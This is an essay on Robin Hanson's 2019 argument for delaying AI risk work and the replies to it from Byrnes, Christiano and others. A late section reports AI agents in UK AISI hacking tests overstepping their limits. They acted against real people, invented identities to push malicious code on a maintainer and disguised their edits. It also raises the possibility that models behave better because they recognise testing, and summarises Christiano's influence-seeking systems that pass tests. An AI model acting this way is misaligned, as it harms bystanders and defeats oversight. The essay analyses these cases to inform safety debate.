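# Robin Hanson's 2019 AI Impacts interview on why AI risk should not be a priority yet

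## The 2019 interview and what Hanson claimed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He made the case in a 5 September interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The group published the recording and transcript on 13 November as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In the interview, "AI risk" mostly means dangers in which very capable systems pursue goals that people do not share and nobody can stop them.

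AI Impacts interviewed Hanson as part of a project on the arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe without special effort. *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes the project, which Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, calls the "AI optimism project". The group spoke to five people it considered relatively optimistic: Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University; Paul Christiano, then on the safety team at OpenAI; Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, then doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI; and Hanson. Hanson fits the label awkwardly because, to the extent that he was optimistic, it was mainly about how much time there was. When Bergal asked how likely AI was to pose a significant risk of harm if nobody made extra safety efforts, he talked about the downside of false alarms and gave no probability.

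### The terms of the argument

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the tasks people do, at least as well as people. Several interviewees use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly the same thing.

FOOM is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself within days or weeks until it far exceeds everything else. Hanson had debated it with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky more than a decade before the interview. He granted that FOOM would be a good reason to start working on AI risk early, because if the decisive system arrives all at once, at a place and date nobody can predict, people can influence it only beforehand. He thought FOOM was possible but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability.

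Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. FOOM is the extreme case. Lumpiness is different from speed, because a field can move fast through many small improvements, or stand still for decades and then leap. Lumpiness matters because it affects how much warning people get. When progress is less lumpy, an observer can learn more from a field's present state about how far it still has to go.

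An outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar past cases, and an inside view is one made from the details of the case at hand. A builder who studies the plans and promises a kitchen in six weeks is taking the inside view, while a client who expects it to take ten because the last few kitchens did is taking the outside view. Hanson relied on the outside view, and wanted AI Impacts to ask people worried about AI whether they would still expect it soon if they used only the outside view. Bergal answered that the disagreement is not just between inside and outside views, because some people with short timelines also extrapolate from a record but choose a different one, such as the growth of computing power.

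### How many people should work on it

Hanson first told the interviewers that "probably now isn't the right time" to prioritize AI risk. He treated timing separately from how much effort AI would eventually deserve, which he thought was a fair bit because AI would be a large part of the world once it arrived. He argued that people would know more and have more resources later, so anyone who wanted to start early needed to show that AI was an exception. He had heard arguments for this and did not find them convincing. His claim about timing is weaker than the claim that AI is safe or that there is nothing to study.

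Hanson said the number of people working on AI risk should be "not zero at any time", because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come to make it a priority, and doing that competently requires working in or near the subject. For this purpose "a dozen could be fine". He could justify perhaps 100 if the work also advanced other fields. His example was decision theory, the study of rational choice, which had arguably been stuck until people worried about AI worked on parts of it that others had neglected. Later he said that 100 people would probably be enough for abstract thinking about what might go wrong, and that ten might be. This time he did not require that the work benefit other fields. He also said that it would be hard to give a very precise number.

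The philosopher David Chalmers had held, in *The Singularity*, that even a 1% chance of machines designing ever more intelligent machines within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it. The paper was a reply to commentaries on an earlier article about that process. Chalmers's minimum was thus roughly the most that Hanson would accept. On the number of researchers, at least, Hanson was closer to people who took the danger seriously than his reputation as a sceptic would suggest.

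### Attention share

Hanson was less concerned about researchers than about what he called "mind space", or attention share, meaning the fraction of those thinking seriously about the future who think about AI risk. He acknowledged that serious AI risk researchers are a tiny share of the world's population. But he thought that very few people are willing to think seriously about the future at all, and that AI risk had taken over a huge part of their attention. He spoke of tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future on the side, many of whom had settled on AI risk although they "really can't do much about it". He would have counted it as a big win if 100 researchers carried on and everybody else found another topic.

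He offered no count to support this. The transcript doesn't show whether AI risk took a fifth of the group's attention or most of it, and it's unclear exactly who belonged to the group. To make the idea more specific, Long first asked about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money, especially those focused on the long-term future. He later suggested looking at what 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recommends to talented young people. Hanson liked the second version. He would advise such people to study the future, work out many scenarios other than the AI risk one, and report what they found.

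How should they divide their time? Hanson's rule was that effort should be roughly proportional to the probability of each scenario, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". Put in symbols, if scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and adjustment *kᵢ*, its share of the total effort is

*pᵢkᵢ* / (*p₁k₁* + *p₂k₂* + … + *pₙkₙ*).

Every *k* starts at 1. People may raise or lower a scenario's *k* only after they have explored the scenario, and then only tentatively. Hanson's reason was that a scenario's importance depends on how extreme its outcomes are, multiplied by how much influence anyone has at each point along the way, and all of those quantities are uncertain.

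The size of the adjustment can outweigh the probabilities. Suppose one scenario has a 20% chance and another a 2% chance. With no adjustment, the first gets ten times the attention of the second. An adjustment of 10 for the second makes them equal, and 100 reverses the ratio. Hanson never said how large the adjustment *k* may get, and when the outcome is human extinction, that is most of what people disagree about. His caution about multiplying uncertain numbers is a fair reason to distrust a large *k*, but not to think the true value is close to 1. By 2019 people had also explored AI risk for well over a decade, so Hanson's own rule justified an adjustment for it more than for scenarios that hardly anyone had looked at.

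Hanson said there had been about half a dozen books on AI risk in the previous few years. To shift attention, he proposed a book with 20 chapters on 20 scenarios, one of which would be AI risk.

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, asked what the other 19 chapter titles would be. Byrnes saw only two main kinds of future. Either technological development halts forever, or AGI becomes central to everything people and societies do, and Byrnes thought the second more likely. Hanson's book *Age of Em* describes a future of whole-brain emulation, in which computers reproduce the workings of particular human brains, but Byrnes expected the emulated people to invent fully artificial intelligence too. If Byrnes wrote a book of this kind, most chapters would therefore cover the risks and opportunities of AGI and the world after it, and the rest would cover things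 like nuclear winter or plagues that end technological civilisation.

Byrnes's reply is hard to dispute as a point about the far future. A long-run scenario in which technology keeps advancing but nobody ever builds human-level AI needs some special explanation, and Hanson did not supply one. But the reply proves less than it seems to about how much attention AI risk should get. Hanson called AI risk "one relatively narrow set of scenarios", whereas Byrnes was counting every future in which AGI matters a great deal. Chapters on an economy of emulated minds and on a machine that escapes its makers would both be about AI, but only the second would be about AI risk in Hanson's sense. One participant in the discussion under Byrnes's post even counted research on brain-computer interfaces as AGI safety, but allowed that Hanson might have something narrower in mind. Much of the disagreement is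 over where one scenario ends and the next begins, and the proportional rule cannot settle that, because its results change whenever someone splits one scenario into three.

The answer also depends on when human-level AI arrives. Byrnes is right about nearly all of the 19 other chapters if it is 20 years off. If it is centuries off, enough could happen first that has nothing to do with AI to fill those chapters easily.

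### Why Hanson thought AI no special threat to our values

Long raised the common argument that AI deserves a large share of attention because it may be the only identified danger that could destroy all value. Hanson called this hyperbole. He argued that anything that kills everybody destroys all the value that would have come from Earth, and that even a bad AI would not destroy whatever alien civilisations might create.

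Hanson then discussed value drift, in which the values of later people or machines move away from ours. Human values have already changed enormously. Each generation has lost control of the next, and Hanson saw no reason to expect our biological descendants to keep most of our values just because they descend from us. Unless something limits the change, he said, one has to model it as a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. If each generation moves a typical distance *s* from its parents, then after *n* generations the typical distance from the starting point is *s*√*n*. That is 10*s* after 100 generations and 100*s* after 10,000, and it keeps growing without limit. Hanson accepted that AIs could drift in the same way. The first ones would fit into our world and serve our purposes, but later ones might not. He argued that this is an old problem that AI does not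 fundamentally change.

A common human nature would limit how far values drift if it pulled each generation back towards some centre. Hanson considered this and said he was "not seeing that". He pointed to how different we are from our distant ancestors, and to better propaganda now and direct tinkering with minds later. This is weak evidence, because we would expect values to have moved a long way under either an unbounded random walk or one with wide bounds.

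The argument also leaves out speed. Suppose machines and humans drift by the same distance per generation, but a human generation takes 25 years and a machine generation three months. A hundred human generations then take 2,500 years, and a hundred machine generations take 25. Both walks are unbounded, but only the machines' walk carries the world far from our values within a lifetime. Hanson established that human descent does not guarantee the values we care about. It does not follow that AI is no worse, though he claimed only that it was "not clear" to him that AI was much worse than other scenarios.

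Hanson had made a version of this argument in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a comment on an earlier article by Chalmers. He argued that the conflicts Chalmers feared between more and less capable creatures are common between generations. He also proposed a familiar remedy, legal contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that the comparison fails because of the difference in power. Humans may have too little to offer a much more capable system, and such a system may have little incentive to respect human law. He added that even among humans, contact between invading and indigenous societies gives little comfort. This reply seems right, and it is strongest against the contracts and the idea that humans living alongside such systems would be in the position of ordinary parents growing old. It does not address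 Hanson's claim that, over a long enough time, we would lose control of our values anyway.

### Hanson and the other interviewees

*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reported that all five interviewees "seemed to believe in non-discontinuous takeoff", meaning that AI would grow more powerful without a sudden jump. The supporting notes cite Christiano, Shah, Gleave and Hanson but not Davis, whose interview focused on other questions, such as whether greater intelligence brings greater power and how hard it is to build a machine that can be switched off. Shah stressed that gradual growth need not be slow, and Gleave thought very fast exponential growth was plausible but a discontinuity extremely unlikely.

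They differed widely on when human-level AI would arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed, with great uncertainty, that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, also by AI Impacts, Davis said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson said it would take at least a century, and perhaps several, because he thought AI had much further to go than its impressive demonstrations suggested.

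Their estimates of the danger are harder to compare, because each answered a slightly different question. Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those now concerned with the long-term future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts, which is different from a 60–70% chance of harm. Christiano, according to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would become one of our major problems within 200 years at below 1%.

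Davis was closest to Hanson in practice because he also saw no urgency. Christiano, Shah and Gleave expected gradual progress, as Hanson did, but still worked on safety, so expecting gradual progress does not by itself lead to Hanson's conclusion. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, the post that announced the transcript, attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk to his longer timeline. Hanson said something similar. He had no objection to Christiano's research strategy on the assumption that present techniques would lead to broad human-level AI within 20 years, but he doubted that assumption and still objected to how much attention the subject received.

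Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, which he described as "(kind of) arguing that I shouldn't be doing AI safety research at all". He objected mainly to Hanson's view of the agency problem, the losses that arise when someone acts on another's behalf with different aims or better information. Shah thought it "crazy" to think those losses stay bounded when the agent is perfectly rational.

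Bergal told Hanson that many of the people AI Impacts had talked to also thought AI risk took up too much mind space, and Hanson then asked what might change the percentage of attention it receives. AI Impacts later added a note to the transcript saying that Bergal was wrong to say many of the interviewees had expressed this view, and had been drawing on private conversations.

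## The argument for waiting until AI systems are concrete

Hanson's view of AI risk starts from a default that he would apply to almost any problem, which is to wait until it has shown itself in a substantial form and then deal with it. He did not set the argument out formally for AI Impacts, but it has five premises:

1. People will know more about AI later than they do now.
2. Resources that people save now will have grown by the time anyone needs them.
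3. Most problems first appear on a small scale, early enough for people to respond.
4. Useful analysis of how a system might fail requires a concrete design.
5. No special reason makes AI an exception.

Most of the effort should therefore wait, while a small group watches for the time to start.

People will almost certainly know more later. In 2019 nobody could say what structure an advanced system would have, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it.

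The point about saved resources depends heavily on how long the wait is. At a real return of *r* a year, a dollar saved for *T* years becomes (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars. At 5%, that is about $1.60 after 10 years and $11.50 after 50. To justify spending it now, a dollar of research today therefore has to do about 1.6 times as much good as a dollar of research in 10 years, or about 11.5 times as much as one in 50 years. Early work may grow too, because researchers who start early can train others.

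Hanson gave car crashes as an example of a problem that appears on a small scale. Each crash is local and kills few people, so engineers can study real crashes instead of imagining them. He accepted that waiting doesn't suit every problem, and that two countries may do better to agree not to build a weapon than to wait until both have it. But he doubted that AI would bring many big problems that require people to coordinate before they see any "concrete signatures" of trouble.

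To support the premise about concrete designs, Hanson described how engineers analyse a large nuclear plant. They consider everything that could go wrong, such as a broken strut or a burst pipe, then consider pairs of failures, and change the design to deal with the worst combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and nobody can list them without knowing the parts. Hanson argued that people often analyse failures that never happen, but almost never from a sparse, abstract description. His argument is convincing for struts and pipes, but less so for hazards that follow from what a system is for. For example, an engineer can know that a reactor will need a reliable way to shut down before anyone has decided where the pipes go.

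Hanson granted that FOOM would be an exception, because there would be no small early problems to learn from and people would have to be ready at all times. In his example, FOOM is equally likely every year and the average wait is two centuries. The chance next year is then 1 in 200, which he called pretty high, and the chance over 20 years is almost 10%. But he may have granted too much, because people preparing for FOOM would still have no design to analyse. If abstract analysis is as unproductive as he thought, their work would be urgent but mostly futile.

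### When to build a field

Bergal raised the argument for field-building, which means recruiting and training researchers before anyone needs their results. On this argument, a growing group of researchers would gather useful knowledge even if AI is far off, and the problems they study now may partly overlap with later ones. Hanson asked the interviewers in reply to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said that you build a field just before you want to use it, and that "building up a field way in advance is crazy".

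The nuclear weapons analogy depends on the thousand-year gap. Nobody in the year 1000 was trying to build a nuclear weapon or knew any of the physics, whereas companies in 2019 were trying to build human-level AI and had working systems that people could study. The better comparison for someone who expects human-level AI within a few years is 1939, just after the discovery of fission and six years before the first bombs, while for Hanson, who thought AI was at least a century away, it is 1845 or earlier. The example shows what follows from a long timeline but isn't evidence for one. Hanson more or less said so when he asked for an argument that the time needed to build the field roughly matches the time left.

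Suppose a field takes 15 years to build. If human-level AI is 200 years away, people should start building the field in 185 years. If it is 50 years away, they should start in 35. If it is 10 years away, they should have started five years ago. If the field then needs another 10 years to do its research, the starting dates become 175 years from now, 25 years from now and 15 years ago.

In practice nobody knows which case they are in. Someone might give a 60% chance to 200 years, 30% to 50 years and 10% to 10 years. A planner who used the average, 136 years, would start building the field in 121 years, with a 40% chance that AI had arrived long before. Hanson answered that progress comes in small steps, so the arrival date should vary little, perhaps 10% either way. With an average of 200 years, the earliest date would be 180 years away, and the field could safely wait 165 years. The rule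 therefore works only if the date is both distant and fairly certain.

He also proposed a tracking system in which experts would list the problems that AI could not yet handle, so that people would know when to start working on AI risk. This is a sensible idea, but the system would have to give at least 15 years' notice, rather than the five that would be enough for many practical preparations. Keeping a few people working on the subject at all times, as Hanson recommended, would help because they could train those who joined later.

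### Byrnes's reasons for starting early

Byrnes agreed completely that there would be more safety work to do once people knew what they were building. But in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* he changed "more" to "even more", because he thought he could list dozens of problems on which researchers were already making progress. One was how to make AI safe if people build it with methods like today's deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Another was how to define limiting an AI to one task precisely enough to design for it. Hanson had looked at a sample of the research and wrote, in a discussion under one of his own posts, that he had seen nothing that seemed worth doing now rather than later.

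Byrnes also argued that chances to make high-leverage decisions were already passing. Today's research affects which kind of AI people end up with, and some kinds will be harder to make safe. The world can fairly easily agree to take another path while a research programme is decades from success, but it is very hard to get everyone not to run working code once it is on a public website. This is the kind of argument Hanson had asked for, since he had said that an unusually early choice point could justify early work. But it requires somebody to be able to recognise a bad path decades ahead, and Hanson's doubts about abstract analysis apply to that.

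Safety research may also take longer than building AI. If human-level AI takes *N* years, the safety research takes *N* + 5, and both start today, the safety research will finish five years after the AI. If the safety research starts *W* years later, it will finish *W* + 5 years after the AI, unless what people learn in the meantime shortens the work. Waiting brings the finishing date forward only if it saves more than *W* years of research. Hanson's premises make some saving likely, but they don't show that it would exceed *W* years.

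Byrnes's last objection was that people can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. He imagined a decade or two of worsening accidents. After each one, people propose plenty of fixes, but these don't work or make the AI less useful, so developers carry on with more powerful designs. Some countries regulate, while others persuade themselves that a more capable system would understand people better and so solve the problem. This seems to be the most damaging of the objections, because the scenario ends badly even though progress is gradual and there are plenty of small failures, as Hanson expects.

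### What Hanson added in 2022

Hanson made the case for waiting again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (23 June 2022), after complaining that people in the field no longer engaged with him. He described a future in which AI develops like earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. In that future, many competing suppliers offer similar systems that improve gradually, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear.

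People today help and harm each other mainly through relationships such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and Hanson expected this to continue as AIs took over these roles. Competition limits the harm, because a tenant can move and an army faces other armies. AIs would also have to compete with other AIs, and people would have AI advisers.

Hanson thought that if a firm lost control of an AI that schedules taxis, and cars stopped going to the right places, the firm would quickly notice and replace the AI. An AI running a whole firm or an army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson compared this to a coup, which owners and governments already know how to guard against. He also saw little reason to worry about other people's firms losing control of their AI. Where a loss of control does hurt bystanders, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants,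 he thought liability insurance was enough. In his view, the machine learning systems of the time were close to each other in ability, and "none seem remotely inclined to mount a coup".

The comparison with coups is useful, but insurance works only if somebody can pay. If a firm and its insurer together have $10 billion, they face the same maximum bill for a $10 billion disaster and a $10 trillion one, so liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The post also treats each loss of control as a separate event. If thousands of firms use copies of the same system, one fault could affect all of them, including the competitors and advisers that Hanson's argument relies on for protection.

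### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Hanson was puzzled that many people who had given up on FOOM still wanted early work. The best-known alternative to FOOM, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), describes two ways gradual progress could end in catastrophe. In the slower one, trial and error is good at reaching goals that people can easily measure. But a police force, for example, can reduce reported crime without preventing any. As institutions hand more decisions to systems that pursue such measures, people slowly lose the ability to steer society.

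In the more sudden version, training produces systems that seek influence. They score well in training because behaving well helps them gain influence, so tests of good behaviour don't remove them. Later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them fail together and people cannot recover.

Hanson (2019) replied in April, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this did not fit what economists know about the agency problem. He took Christiano to mean that as AIs get smarter, losses from the agency problem grow so fast that people end up far worse off than before. An agent whose employer cannot see everything the agent knows and does can earn extra, which economists call agency rents. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents and the employer's losses grow in proportion to the value of the activity. Economists have found many things that make the agency problem harder, such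 as hidden actions and noisy information about results, but smarter agents are not among them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

Christiano rejected this reading in a reply under the post. He feared that people would lose influence over the future as AIs gained it, which he thought was not very different from the familiar worry that AIs will come to own most capital. He added that the economists' models assume the employer is perfectly rational too, and that a gap in ability should have much the same effect as a gap in information. In his view, the child ruler gets into trouble when the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers, because the child can then keep up only by leaving more and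 more decisions to advisers the child cannot understand.

Hanson answered that a post about people getting what they measure instead of what they want was plainly about the agency problem. He said that some models do pair a less than rational employer with a perfectly rational agent, and that the agent doesn't earn huge extra rents in them. Five months later he told AI Impacts that Christiano's reply had baffled him.

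Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature in 2020 with this dispute in mind. They found Hanson's reading of Christiano's post reasonable, given how Christiano had written it. Christiano told them that ordinary agency rents would be enough. AIs could grow rich from these rents while people also grew richer, much as Americans gain from a rising China unless there is a conflict. The harm would come later, when the AIs used their accumulated wealth. Models of agency rents do not cover what agents do with their wealth.

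Carlier and Davidson also found that the literature gives Hanson less support than he supposed. After a long search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the employer knows every action open to the agent. The second assumption excludes the danger that an AI might do something harmful its owner never thought of. Hanson was right that Christiano had not shown that smarter agents are worse. But economists had hardly studied agents smarter than their employers, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

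Hanson said that Christiano's argument, even if correct, gave no reason to start early. This overlooks Christiano's concern that people might not manage a serious response until they had a clear warning. Christiano also thought that if people dealt well with small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Fixing small problems as they appear could therefore hide how large the remaining problem is.

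### Crying wolf

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. If there is no takeover by the end of 2029, many people will remember his warning as a false alarm, even though saying the risk is high is not the same as predicting a takeover. Hanson had worried about this effect in 2019. He said that enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and people had stopped listening. Others had warned for 70 years or more that the robots were about to arrive. He worried that the public might respond too late when the danger became real because it had heard the warning so often.

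Long pointed out that most people working on AI safety officially claimed only a small chance of something very important. Hanson thought this would be easy to get across if there were only 100 experts and not also 100,000 fans, because experts can add the right caveats but cannot control what their fans say. He cited computer security as a field whose experts gave measured warnings and were roughly right. But he said most firms ignored those warnings because they had more immediate business concerns, so measured warnings may not get anyone to act even though they protect a field's credibility.

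Byrnes replied that almost everything he had read by advocates of AI safety, inside and outside the field, carefully said that nobody knows when human-level AI will come. He admitted it was something of an open secret that many people working on the subject full-time thought it fairly likely within 10 or 20 years, or at least within their lifetimes. He and Hanson had presumably read different things, and neither had kept a count. Even so, the danger of crying wolf is a reason to be careful about publicity, and a hundred researchers can study a problem without telling the public that it is urgent.

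### Whether the warnings have come

By late 2026 there were concrete failures to examine. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an AI agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, taking 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

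In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

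AISI had made this easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking and, in some runs, misconfiguring the instructions so that the task seemed impossible within its limits. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and they also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model had not stayed within its limits. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They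 found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

This is close to what Hanson had predicted. A real system failed on a small scale, a person stopped it, and AISI could respond to a specific problem by tightening its controls on internet access and monitoring tests as they run. There were other cases. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By Hanson's own standard, such failures mean it is time to work on the problem, and someone who accepted his whole argument in 2019 could agree without contradicting themselves.

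They give less support to the idea that people can do most of the preparation once they see the failures. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its alignment study within three months. It could work that quickly only because it already had people who knew how to run such a study. If a field with that expertise takes 15 years to build, somebody had to begin around 2011. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

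The new controls limit a model's access without changing what it tries to do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized they were being tested. If test awareness explains much of the improvement, small failures could become rarer in tests while the underlying problem remains, and people would lose the warnings that Hanson's argument needs.

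Not all economists favour waiting. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026) argued in September that people must try to understand AI's possible effects now, so that they don't discover its potential for harm "only after it is too late to avert". Myerson was mainly concerned with power, because AI could replace much of the educated middle class that manages large organisations and so leave those organisations larger and in fewer hands. This danger differs from that of an AI escaping control, and Myerson wrote seven years after the interview, when there was much more to observe.

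Still, the two economists drew different conclusions from the history of technology. Hanson expected AI to resemble earlier technologies unless someone showed otherwise. Myerson thought this history could mislead, because motors replaced muscle and electric communication made human brains more useful, whereas AI can replace human intelligence. He conceded that all current predictions of AI's social effects are only informed speculation, but saw that uncertainty as a reason for caution, above all in the countries that adopt AI first.

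## Small steps or sudden jumps, and the debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson's longest argument over whether AI would develop like earlier technologies was with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It began in 2008 with posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The exchange ran until 2013 and fills about 700 pages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review on the forum LessWrong, covers all of it.

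Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to be extremely important, but they disagreed about whether one system could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought one could, "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In their live debate, the recurring image of such a system was a brain in a box in a basement. Hanson also expected fast growth, but he thought that AIs, their owners and the economy around them would speed up together.

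Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also thought that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, so a system that found the missing insights would need no new hardware. In his view, rivals could not easily copy its improvements, because AI projects were built so differently. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, as car designs had, which would make improvements easy to share.

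Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition. He said they would rush to answer a careless remark by somebody famous, while his own criticisms had "just been sitting and waiting". Christiano, however, had replied to him that April, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that a new Go program counted against Hanson's view. But when the writer Richard Hanania later tried to get both men onto a podcast, Yudkowsky didn't reply.

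### Why the number of steps matters

Hanson gives an example in which everything depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year and takes 200 years on average to arrive. The chance that it comes within 20 years is 1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰, or about 9.5%.

Now suppose AI needs 100 discoveries, one after another, each taking two years on average. The average wait is still 200 years, but quick and slow steps tend to cancel out. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, falls from 200 years to 200/√100, or 20 years. This matches Hanson's remark that the date might vary by 10% either way. There is practically no chance that all 100 discoveries arrive within the first 20 years.

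Most of this protection comes from the first few insights. Requiring two instead of one lowers the chance of finishing within 20 years to 1.8%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.4%. With Yudkowsky's ten, it would be about one in nine million. The number of insights therefore matters much less than it seems to, as long as the average total time really is 200 years.

But nobody knows the average. If there is a one in ten chance that the average is 20 years, this alone adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, however small the steps are. Someone who thinks only ten insights are missing would also struggle to be sure that each will take 20 years. So small steps give plenty of warning only to people who know roughly how many are left.

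### The record of past innovation

Hanson's most precise evidence for small steps came from citations. The most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations, and this holds across fields and periods. He also remembered data on the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The improvement was fairly smooth, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total. He thought one reason for such gradual progress is that big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work.

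Older software also improved mostly in small steps, according to a 2013 comparison by Katja Grace that Hernandez and Brown (2020) cite in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Grace compared progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, and found that improvements formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. She warned that the data were often noisy, and that people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

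In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes objected to the citation argument with two examples. The Poincaré conjecture in mathematics went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but until his proof nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. Nobody knew how close powered flight was, either, until the Wright brothers achieved it. Citations in mathematics and engineering follow the same pattern as in other fields, so the pattern is compatible with sudden advances.

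This objection seems right. If citations look the same in every field, they cannot distinguish fields that have sudden breakthroughs from fields that don't. The locomotive series is better evidence because it measures performance. But it starts when locomotives already worked, whereas the Wright brothers' flight was when aeroplanes first worked. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether human-level AI is more like the improvement of locomotives or the first flight.

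Hanson admitted that AlphaGo, the Go program with which Google DeepMind beat a leading professional in 2016, looked like a jump, though no larger than others in 70 years of computing. He recalled a blog post which found that Go programs had jumped ahead of their trend over time, but not ahead of their trend relative to computing power. This suggests that AlphaGo did not depend on an extraordinary insight. But similar jumps could still surprise people who follow the trend over time, because a rich company can greatly increase the computing power it uses on a problem within a year.

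### Tools, brains and thresholds

Hanson expected progress to come mostly in small steps because he thought that minds, like industries, get most of their value from many specific tools and relatively little from a few general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will make only a small difference overall.

Hanson compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, in which 100 lines take up 90% of the running time. Because the brain runs its parts in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist could understand nearly all of that volume and still know little about how the whole brain works. He accepted that there might be a "mother lode" of simple and powerful ideas that nobody had found yet, but he wanted a reason to believe it existed.

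Humans are the obvious candidate for such a reason. Yudkowsky had argued that humans outcompeted animals that had a head start of millions of years because human minds have a better architecture, or overall design. Hanson replied that human and chimpanzee brains have pretty much the same architecture, but that humans are somewhat better at watching others, copying them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds. He argued that these modest improvements together let people build up culture over generations, and that culture let them outcompete other animals.

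A commenter on the transcript accepted all of this biology but drew a different conclusion. If modest changes to the brain gave humans control over chimpanzees, modest changes to an AI might also have enormous effects. A leading lab that improved its system gradually could cross the threshold for such effects without noticing. To show that people will get enough warning, Hanson would have to argue either that there are no such thresholds or that people can see them coming.

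Byrnes described how this might happen. Version 3 of a system might make little use of existing tools, such as software, books and computer networks, while version 4 might be able to use them all. He thought a transition within weeks or months was reasonably likely, though he wasn't very confident.

The reader's point is correct, and Hanson's own account supports it, since he said that in human evolution "there was just a threshold passed". The human case is weaker evidence about speed. Culture took a very long time to make humans dominant, but chimpanzees still could do nothing about it.

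### How much architecture matters

Long asked what evidence would change Hanson's mind. As a former AI researcher, Hanson had noticed that papers often credited a system's architecture when most of its performance seemed to come from the work of making it run. He suggested building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measuring how much each factor contributed to performance. A 10% improvement from a better architecture would be useful but change little about when AI arrives, while a hundredfold improvement could suddenly put one team far ahead of everyone else.

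In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson acknowledged that recent systems had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks with fairly simple architectures. He said this suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He still thought FOOM was unlikely, because the systems did almost nothing to improve themselves and the best were not much better than the second and third best.

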